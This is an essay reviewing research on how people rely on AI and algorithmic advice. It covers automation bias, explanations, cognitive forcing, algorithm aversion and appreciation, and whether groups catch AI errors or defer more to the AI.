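Goddard's review includes one study in which making users aware of a system's reasoning led to more appropriate reliance, but later work has largely failed to confirm this. In theory, seeing why a system recommends something should help people notice when its reasons are bad.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, listed 29 comparisons from studies of AI explanations and checked whether people working with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 comparisons, they did not. In three more they did, but people did as well when shown only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. People working with the AI also did better in the remaining five, the only ones in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer.

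One of the five was a maze task. The AI advises whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and it can explain a "yes" by highlighting the route. Finding a route is slow, but following a highlighted one with a finger takes seconds, and if it runs through a wall the explanation is wrong. (There might still be another route, so a bad path does not prove that the answer is "no".)

Most explanations don't help people check an AI's advice. The most common kind shows which pieces of information influenced the AI most. If a program predicts that a defendant will commit another crime and highlights his age and earlier convictions, a judge learns what influenced the prediction but still can't check it. She may find the reasons plausible and trust the program more, whether or not the prediction is right. Fok and Weld cite studies in which adding an explanation increased trust, in one case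 regardless of the explanation's quality.

Their theory predicts the pattern in their table well, but they could see the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites more direct evidence from five experiments with 731 participants in total. In those experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out independently.

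Romeo and Conti (2025) came to a similar view in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 journal articles published between 2015 and 2025. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Their review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations, so its evidence probably overlaps little with Fok and Weld's.

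In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw explanations took correct advice more often, but the explanations may have made them follow the AI more in general. If an AI is better than the people using it, following it more improves their accuracy even if they have not become any better at spotting its mistakes.

### Answering first

People who see a recommendation before thinking about a problem tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. To prevent this, Zana Buçinca and colleagues developed cognitive forcing functions, which are program features that make people think before they can accept the advice, usually by asking for their own answer first. In their experiments, people who answered first over-relied on the advice less than people who saw it straight away. People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait known as need for cognition, benefited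 most.

Raees and Papangelis also report positive effects of cognitive forcing on appropriate reliance, but the effect seems to depend on the circumstances. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave participants logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation at once, some saw them only after giving an answer, and some never saw them. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, participants under time pressure over-relied more when they saw the advice at once than in the other conditions, and they answered faster. Without time pressure there was no such difference. Delaying the advice may therefore help most when people are in a hurry, but employers would also be least willing to slow them down then.

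Their smaller experiment, with 159 people, switched the timer on and off during the session. Once participants had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same after the timer was switched off. If this happens at work, a doctor who learned to use a diagnostic tool during a busy period may go on accepting its advice quickly even when there is more time.

Cognitive forcing also failed in a study, cited by *AI Watchdog*, of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. All three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with low need for cognition, who probably need the help most. An answer they give without much thought may not protect them from the advice that follows, and they would have had few grounds for defending it in a judgement this uncertain.

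Language models produce long texts and plans as well as single answers, so users can't always write down their own version first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested forcing functions with 214 participants on the plans that an AI writes before it carries out a writing task. A design called Assumptions reduced over-reliance most without increasing mental load. Participants thought another design, called What-If, was more helpful, so choosing between the two by user preference would favour the less effective one.

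### Required checks and organisational rules

Organisations can also make checking compulsory, but a rule alone may do little. In the hiring experiment, the responsibility group read that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, yet they did not open significantly more pages than people who had not read this.

Software can enforce a rule, though people find ways around it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. American regulators began investigating the update four months later, and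 it was still unclear how well the changes worked when the paper was written.

They also compare how the US Army and Navy use similar weapons. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track incoming missiles and aircraft, and both can fire without a human order, although an operator can stop them. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgement. The Navy gave people more of the work. Several trained sailors help identify each aircraft, and a Navy training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may not be working properly.

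During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the units misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of these incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to approve each shot, but the operators had learned to trust the system and react quickly, and they wrongly confirmed the target.

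The Navy's approach has also failed. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack.

The comparison is suggestive, but we can't tell from a few accidents which policy is safer without knowing how many decisions each system got right. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned. The crew may have misread the display under stress without distrusting it. Still, the *Vincennes* deaths came from a failure to use correct information from the machine, and a rule that only guards against over-reliance would not have prevented them.

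(Another common safeguard is a second person, but in a flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues cite, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.)

### The cost of caution

A measure that makes people reject more wrong advice can also make them reject more right advice. Swaroop and colleagues suggest this might happen when people answer before seeing the advice, because experts who have already put time and effort into their own answer may pay less attention to the recommendation. The devil's advocate in *Beyond Recommender* also led people to reject more wrong advice and more right advice.

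Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right. The group in the earlier example followed 72 of the AI's 80 right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones, so it decided 82 of 100 cases correctly. Suppose the group now has to answer first, and as a result follows only 64 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Its over-reliance rate falls from 50% to 30%, but its under-reliance rate rises from 10% to 20%. It decides only 78 cases correctly, 64 by following right answers and 14 by rejecting wrong ones.

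For yes/no decisions the general formula is:

accuracy = a × (1 − under-reliance rate) + (1 − a) × (1 − over-reliance rate)

where *a* is the share of advice that is right. If the under-reliance rate rises by one percentage point, the over-reliance rate must fall by a / (1 − a) points to make up for it. That is 4 points when the AI is right 80% of the time and 49 points when it is right 98% of the time. The better the system, the more a general increase in caution costs. An institution might still accept lower accuracy if wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections, for instance when the AI recommends irreversible surgery.

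Some interventions aim only to reduce how much people rely on automated advice. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports one such reduction, and telling people that a participant is an AI might also lower their reliance on it. Lower reliance is an improvement only if the suggestions people stop using are mostly bad.

Rejecting good advice can easily do more harm than accepting bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers, first unaided and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer about 35% of the time, a high rate of over-reliance. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician rejected the correction about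 36% of the time.

The two rates are almost the same, but they apply to different numbers of answers. The physicians were wrong 215 times on their own, and the model's help gave them a net gain of about 87 correct answers. If the model had been right in all 215 cases, they would have accepted about 138 corrections and rejected 77, so a net gain of 87 would mean that they lost about 51 answers to bad advice. If the model was right in fewer of those cases, the losses to bad advice were even smaller relative to the rejected corrections. Training these physicians to be more sceptical could have made them less accurate.

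Doctors with a language model often do no better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial on treatment decisions in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than physicians without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second opinion, but in neither case did doctors with the AI show a clear advantage over the AI alone.

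A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covering experiments in many fields, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. When the AI is better, people who have no good way to tell its errors from its correct answers are likely to make things worse by overruling it, and a measure that only encourages them to overrule it more often will not help them tell the difference.

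A more promising approach is to vary the help from case to case. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting reoffending in which people saw the AI's recommendation only when the AI was more likely than they were to be right, and their accuracy improved. Such a system has to estimate the person's accuracy as well as the AI's. It may also make people rely more on the advice they do see, because without time pressure the alien-medicine participants relied more on immediate advice when they saw it for only some of the puzzles.

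The right help may differ between people too. In both of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people who over-relied more in the first half of the session tended to over-rely more in the second. When the form of help varied from puzzle to puzzle, only the people who did not tend to over-rely were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without AI. An exploratory analysis suggested that delaying the advice could make the over-reliers more accurate, while the others might do better with a different form of help.

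## When do people reject algorithmic advice, and when do they prefer it?

Someone who rejects an algorithm's correct advice may be just as dismissive of human advice, so studies of algorithm aversion compare how people respond to each. Researchers have found both algorithm aversion and a preference for algorithmic advice, depending on how they set up the comparison.

Algorithm aversion is harmful because algorithms often forecast better than people. In this research, an "algorithm" can be any formula based on evidence, however simple. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that formulas beat human judges at predicting things like academic success and parole violations. A 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies found that algorithms were 10% more accurate on average.

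### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite both reviews and ask why people still choose the human. They suspected that people give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and ran five studies to test this.

In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They had to predict how real former students had ranked in their class, as a percentile, from details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. A statistical model did the same task with the same details.

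Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. A third made their own forecasts and saw the model's as well, and the control group skipped the practice. Everyone then made ten official forecasts. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

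The model's forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. But participants who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not put participants off their own forecasts in the same way.

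Two more studies, run online with 410 and 1,036 people, repeated the design with a different task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's forecasts still made them less likely to bet on it. In another study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and an earlier participant's, rather than between the model's and their own. Seeing the model's forecasts again made them less likely to bet on it, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. Pride probably plays some part, since people bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own, though this comparison is between separate studies.

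The people who saw both sets of forecasts had the best information, and across the five studies 83% of them saw the model beat the human. Even so, they were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it forecast, although in the smaller airline study the difference could have been due to chance.

The remaining study showed 206 people both sets of forecasts and varied how they earned their bonus. People who only had to come within 20 percentiles of the truth bet on the model less often than people paid under stricter rules. They were no less confident in the model but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67 on a five-point scale), which suggests that people see less need for help when a task seems easy.

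### Lost confidence or better information?

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In their studies, however, the model's mistakes were smaller on average than the human's. If anything, this strengthens the conclusion, since the smaller mistakes reduced confidence more.

The participants' estimates in the first study suggest that they were also correcting inflated expectations.

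| | Saw neither | Saw own forecasts | Saw model's forecasts | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Confidence in own forecasts (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Guess: share of the model's forecasts within 5 percentiles | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% |
| Guess: share of own forecasts within 5 percentiles | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% |

Judging by the average bonuses, the model came within 5 percentiles about 18% of the time and the participants about 14%. People who had never seen the model work therefore greatly overestimated its accuracy, and those who had seen it work overestimated it less. It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model after seeing this evidence.

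People who had watched only the model, and had not yet seen how poor their own forecasts were, wrongly expected to be more accurate than the model (33% against 28%). People who had seen both sets of forecasts thought the model was more accurate (37% against 32%), but across the studies, people who had seen the model perform bet on the human most of the time.

Confidence doesn't fully explain the choices either. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before most would bet on it. In the larger airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state's rank exactly right. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it forecast and 55% if they had.

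People also thought models were better than humans at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may expect a person to learn from an error but a model to keep making them.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up with four more studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people object to having no say in an algorithm's forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict 20 high-school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who had to choose between using only their own forecasts and using the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among people who could shift each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73%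 among those who could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students.

In a study with 816 people, participants were more likely to choose a forecasting model when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. The model was chosen by 47% of people who could not change its forecasts, 71% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those with a limit of 5, and 68% of those with a limit of 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles makes almost no difference to a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, and people with this limit adjusted forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

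Adjusting the model also seemed to protect people's opinion of it. In the last study, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done, and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had to accept its forecasts.

Small adjustments to a model's forecasts do little harm to accuracy. In the second round, people who adjusted within a limit of 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 on average, about the same as people who used the model unchanged (18.2). People who used it however they liked missed by 20.3, and people who used only their own judgement missed by 24.5. These people had chosen their methods, so the careful forecasters may have chosen the better ones. In an airline study with 1,040 people, letting people overrule half of the model's forecasts raised the share choosing the model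 from 47% to 77%, but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who could not make changes.

Letting people adjust a poor algorithm's forecasts would probably also make them use it more, because the feeling of control doesn't depend on the algorithm's accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues tested only models that forecast better than the participants, and they say they can't be sure people would accept a much worse one.

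Their first study also included people who saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as much as they wanted. These people's forecasts were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who didn't see the model's forecasts. Seeing the model's forecast therefore moved people about 56% of the way towards it, which would be a weight of advice of 0.56, though this is only approximate because it compares different people. Similar participants mostly refused to hand over all their decisions to the model, but people gave its forecasts a lot of weight when they could treat them as advice.

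### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured weight of advice and found that people prefer algorithms. In several of their experiments, everyone received the same number as advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The number was usually the average of many people's guesses, so both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

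| Task | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph (202 people) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' positions in the charts (215 people) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether someone would find a possible date attractive, funny and good company (286 people) | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues expected the third result to surprise other researchers. They described that experiment to 119 academics, recruited mainly through a society for research on judgement, and asked them to predict the outcome. The academics expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight, but participants gave the algorithm's advice 0.11 more. Researchers evidently believed in algorithm aversion more strongly than the evidence justified.

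People still preferred the algorithm when the two advisers were presented side by side. Of 52 people who could choose whose advice to see on the photograph task, 39 chose the algorithm over another participant.

The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues but gave participants no information about past performance. They found that 88% of people bet on the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66% bet on it over their own. People who choose themselves over an algorithm may therefore be overrating their own judgement without particularly disliking algorithms.

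The two teams' results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier studies who had not seen the model make forecasts either preferred it to the human or were indifferent. Aversion appeared after people saw the model err, and Logg's participants never saw an algorithm err. Simply telling people a model's average error may also put them off. In the follow-up's airline study, participants read that the model was wrong by 4.3 ranks on average, and only 47% chose it when they could not adjust it, compared with 66% in Logg's study. But they were also committing to their choice for 20 states instead of one, which may explain some of the gap.

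Logg and colleagues found that experts did not share the preference for algorithmic advice. They gave four estimation tasks to 301 people online and 70 professionals who worked on national security for the American government. Two tasks were about politics, such as forecasting whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's, but the professionals gave little weight to any advice. Because the professionals also ignored advice from humans, this was not algorithm aversion, but it hurt their accuracy. The two groups forecast about equally well after advice labelled as human, but the online participants did better than the professionals after advice labelled as an algorithm's, because they gave it more weight.

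The professionals differed from the online participants in other ways (67 of the 70 were men, for instance), so expertise may not fully explain their different results. Experience had a different effect among the radiologists who read mammograms with planted errors. The most experienced rejected more wrong suggestions than the others without rejecting more correct ones. An experiment in which the advice is always wrong may not distinguish people who ignore all advice from people who can tell good advice from bad.

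People who prefer an algorithm to a human adviser can still give its advice too little weight. In another experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one randomly chosen person's estimate and the algorithm's as based on 314 people's estimates. Participants showed algorithm appreciation, giving the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. For the greatest accuracy, they should have averaged their own guess with the person's, a weight of 0.5, and adopted the algorithm's estimate almost completely, a weight near 1. They therefore underweighted the algorithm's advice by 0.66 and the person's by 0.26.

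### Harder tasks

Bogert and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithmic advice grows as a task gets harder. Participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000, and the easy pictures were enlarged corners of the hard ones. In all three experiments, the extra weight that people gave to advice labelled as an algorithm's, compared with advice labelled as other people's, was 0.035 to 0.038 greater on the hard pictures. In the second experiment, each person received both kinds of advice and gave them about equal weight on the easy pictures.

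This effect is small. In the first experiment, people gave advice from either source 0.13 to 0.15 more weight on the hard pictures, and the increase was only slightly larger for the algorithm. Other researchers have found that difficulty has no effect or the opposite effect. Bogert and colleagues argue that they varied difficulty more than earlier experiments had. Counting is also a special case, because a picture with 5,000 heads is hard for a person but doesn't seem hard for a computer. People might react differently to a task that seems hard for both.

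In their third experiment, people penalized an algorithm more than a crowd for bad advice, a reaction similar to the one Dietvorst and colleagues found. But the penalty did not eliminate the algorithm's initial advantage. On easy pictures, people still gave its bad advice about 0.06 more weight than the crowd's, though the margin of error extends almost to zero.

### Capability and personal treatment

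In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the conflicting results with a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants, published in *Psychological Bulletin*. In their theory, people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than a human at the task and the task does not need personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer the human.

*Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, an article from MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works, reports that people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or dating a painting. They tend to reject it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even where it does as well as people, because they want someone to consider them as individuals. They reject it for running an experiment with human participants because it seems less competent.

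To test the theory, raters judged each decision in the studies on both conditions. The table comes from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and leaves out eight extreme results. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the average reactions to AI and to humans, in standard deviations. It is positive when people preferred AI. The prediction interval is the range that should contain the true effects of 80% of similar studies.

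| AI seems more capable? | Needs personal treatment? | Number of results | Average *d* | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 106 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Only the first row has a positive average, which fits the theory well. The pattern also holds when the researchers divide the tasks differently or exclude the weaker studies.

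The theory does less well at predicting individual results. The spreads imply that, contrary to the theory, people would prefer the human in roughly a fifth of cases in the first row and the AI in roughly a sixth to a fifth of cases in the last two rows. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads suggests that the four categories explain between a quarter and just over a third of the real variation in results, depending on where the researchers draw the lines between categories. That is a lot for two yes/no questions, but most of the variation has other causes.

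Capability seems to matter more than personal treatment. Qin and colleagues also sorted the tasks by AI's perceived capability and by how emotional the tasks were. Where AI seemed less capable, people clearly preferred humans (about −0.5), whether or not the task was emotional. Where it seemed more capable, they were close to neutral (0.07 and 0.18). Personal treatment does help identify when people prefer AI, but the evidence that it can outweigh superior capability comes from the second row, which has only 27 results from 14 samples.

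A sceptic could also say that the capability half of the theory is nearly true by definition, since people will of course prefer AI where they think it is better. The raters judged how capable AI seems, and a rater who dislikes the idea of AI doing a task may well rate it as less capable at that task. The claim would be more informative if they had measured something independent of people's preferences, such as the AI's actual accuracy.

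Rating whole tasks also misses the effect that Dietvorst and colleagues found. Their participants all had the same task and model, but their preference depended on whether they had seen the model's results. A theory about perceived capability can explain this, because seeing errors lowers perceived capability, but a single rating for business-school forecasts can't. Logg's matchmaking task raises a similar problem, because predicting romantic attraction seems like a job for a human, yet participants gave the algorithm more weight. A defender of the theory could reply that participants were predicting a stranger's taste and did not need personal treatment themselves.

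The meta-analysis covers studies published between 2000 and 2022. They include early research on websites and automated pumps as well as research on hiring algorithms and robots, but almost none on today's chatbots.

### The average preference

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average preference for humans (*d* = −0.21). A randomly chosen person reacting to a human would respond more favourably than one reacting to AI about 56% of the time. The four rows of the table above average about −0.22 if every result counts equally. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

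Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Only 67 of their 440 results are based on what people did. The rest are based on measures such as attitudes and intentions, which may not predict behaviour well. For example, a customer might say in a survey that she prefers music chosen by a person, but still listen to an algorithm's playlists.

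Esade's article *Not all AI is created equal* reports that people are more willing to trust AI that assists them than AI that clumsily imitates a person, and that resistance to AI may be fading. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis of 287 results from over 119,000 people, similarly found that acceptance depends on the AI's role and how human it seems, as well as its capability. An AI that joins a group's discussion is closer to an agent than a tool, so findings about forecasting formulas may not apply to it.

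### How automation bias and algorithm aversion can both be true

In some experiments, people follow a machine's wrong advice, and in others, they prefer a worse human forecaster to an algorithm. These findings may not be opposites, because the experiments measure different behaviour and compare the algorithm with different things.

| Experiments | What people have instead of the algorithm | What researchers measure | Result |
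|---|---|---|---|
| The four medical studies that Goddard pooled | No computer advice | Wrong decisions | More errors with wrong advice (54% against 42%) |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 | Their own forecasts or another participant's | Which forecasts they bet on | Fewer bets on the algorithm after seeing it forecast |
| Logg and colleagues, advice tasks | The same advice, labelled as human | Weight of advice | More weight for the algorithm |
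| Zehnle and colleagues | A human alternative | Mostly attitudes | Slight preference for humans |

One person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion in a single decision. Suppose a surveyor correctly estimates that a repair will cost £20,000, but her software estimates £30,000. Without checking the software's figure, she raises her estimate to £24,000. This is automation bias, because she would not have made the error without the software. She also shows algorithm aversion if she would have given the same wrong figure more weight coming from a colleague (0.5 rather than 0.4) and raised her estimate to £25,000.

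The two kinds of experiment also give people different reasons to use the machine. Following an alert saves a busy doctor the work of checking. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, betting on the model saved no work, because everyone had to make their own ten forecasts anyway. If people often follow automated advice to save effort, this design would not show it.

Whether people notice the errors may matter most. People who follow wrong advice usually don't realise it is wrong, so the error doesn't lower their trust unless somebody points it out later. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true result after every practice forecast, so they could see that the model was off nearly every time. A driver may use a navigation app for months without noticing that its routes are ten minutes too slow, then stop using it when it sends him to a closed bridge. People may therefore reject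 algorithms where results come back quickly and over-rely on them where results come back late or never, even if the algorithms are equally accurate.

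## Do groups correct these errors or make them worse?

Experiments suggest that groups often fail to catch more of these errors than people working alone, and that some groups follow wrong advice more often. A second person should catch some of the errors that the first one misses. Suppose a warning system fails to report a fault, and a guard watching alone overlooks it three times in ten. Two guards watching independently would both overlook it only about nine times in a hundred. But if each guard leaves the checking to the other or to the system, the second adds little.

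### Crews of one and two

Airliners fly with two pilots, so researchers studying cockpit automation had a practical reason to study pairs. Earlier research gave them reason to expect that a second person could either reduce errors or increase them. People often do better at familiar tasks when someone else is present, but they also tend to put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing.

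*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on her research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 48 students used a simple flight simulator alone and another 96 used it in pairs. The pilot kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or a gauge went into the red. An automated aid announced most of these events and the right response to each. It failed to announce six events, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and map were always right.

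In each pair, both students were responsible for watching the instruments, but only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Across all the crews, the students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Skitka gives only the combined averages, so there may have been a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely. If a person alone missed about 31% of the unannounced events, two people watching independently would both miss only about 10%. Judging by the spread of the scores, a gap that big would very probably have been significant.

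The researchers also varied the training. Crews who learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and crews who learned that they must check followed 3.31. Crews who learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59. No form of training reduced omission errors, perhaps because a missing alert, unlike a wrong instruction, gives a trained person nothing to check.

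This is probably the flight-simulation study that Kupfer and colleagues cite in favour of training, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence. But it shows that the benefit of training is limited, since the crews with the best training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Skitka reports that automation bias persisted in a companion NASA simulation with professional pilots. But all of those pilots flew in crews of two, so the simulation can't show whether the second pilot helped. The evidence that a second person makes no difference comes from students with a few minutes' practice, whose co-pilots were busy with arithmetic. Professional crews train to cross-check each other and might do better.

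### Groups that discuss the advice

Pairs in the simulator could complete the task without talking. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues studied groups that had to talk and agree on an answer. They asked 326 people online to predict whether real defendants in Florida had committed another crime within two years. Participants saw eight details about each defendant, such as age and earlier convictions, and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used to estimate this risk.

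Ninety-three participants decided alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a chatroom until all members chose the same answer. Everyone first did practice cases on their own, learning after each one whether they and COMPAS had been right.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Under-reliance rate (rejected right advice) | 37% | 24% |
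| Over-reliance rate (followed wrong advice) | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI, COMPAS, more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. The difference in accuracy between groups and individuals could easily be due to chance, and groups were about as accurate as COMPAS, which was right in about 57% of the cases.

Groups would have compared better with individuals if the AI had been more accurate. Under the earlier formula for yes/no decisions, groups with these two error rates do better than individuals whenever the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, groups would get 72% of cases right and individuals 61%. If it were right only 40% of the time, groups would get 50% and individuals 53%. These figures assume that people would follow the advice at the same rates, but practice with a much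 better or worse AI would probably change those rates.

Groups also had little to gain from discussing this task. In a pilot study, people without the AI got 47.5% of the cases right, slightly worse than guessing, so few groups can have included an expert whom the others should have followed. All the members saw the same details, so they had no new facts to share with each other.

Groups narrowed the racial gap in accuracy. Individuals judged 48% of Black defendants and 62% of white defendants correctly, while groups judged 57% and 59% correctly. The gap narrowed partly because groups did worse than individuals on white defendants. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on four other measures of how fairly they judged the defendants.

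### Why groups might defer more

One reason may be that some groups let the AI settle disagreements. In the chat logs, one participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." An AI may appeal as a tiebreaker because it seems neutral and nobody has to give in to a teammate.

This habit alone could account for most of the difference between groups and individuals. People who worked alone followed the AI's answer 53% of the time when it was wrong and 63% when it was right. Suppose each group member leans towards the AI's answer at these same rates, groups of three go with their majority, and pairs who disagree go with the AI. The 49 groups of three and 43 pairs (some people dropped out) would together follow wrong advice 65% of the time and right advice 77% of the time. The actual figures were 68% and 76%.

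The match may be a coincidence. The calculation assumes that members form their views independently, that every case is equally hard, and that every divided pair gives way to the AI. It also predicts that pairs follow wrong advice much more often than groups of three (78% against 55%), which researchers could check. If the calculation is right, the members of these groups were no more trusting or careless than people working alone. Similarly, if a hiring committee settles split votes by the software's score, the score decides more cases the more often members disagree.

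One result counts against this explanation. Chiang and colleagues found that groups whose members thought differently followed the AI in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for other groups. Under this explanation, the varied groups should have followed it more often, because they should have had more disagreements to settle. Before the experiment, each participant had judged eight defendants alone, which showed how much race and the seriousness of the charge influenced their predictions. The researchers counted a group as varied if even its two most similar members leaned in opposite directions on at least one of these factors.

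The varied groups were no more accurate, however, and when two defendants differed only in race, these groups tended to judge the Black defendant less likely to reoffend. Only 13 of the 92 groups counted as varied, and Chiang and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and warn against reading much into it. Still, disagreement may sometimes lead people to re-examine the details of the case, while at other times they just look for a way to end the argument.

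Conformity might explain why varied groups relied less on the AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) recounts Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong answer to an easy question in 37% of trials. In a varied group, a member who doubts the AI may find it easier to say so because somebody else has already objected. The chat logs contain only anecdotes about this. In one group, a participant who thought a defendant would probably reoffend ended up offering to go with whatever the others thought.

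But when groups correctly overruled the AI, their members were more confident in the decision than individuals who did the same (4.09 versus 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups overrule the AI mainly when one member is sure it is wrong, and accept its answer when everyone is unsure.

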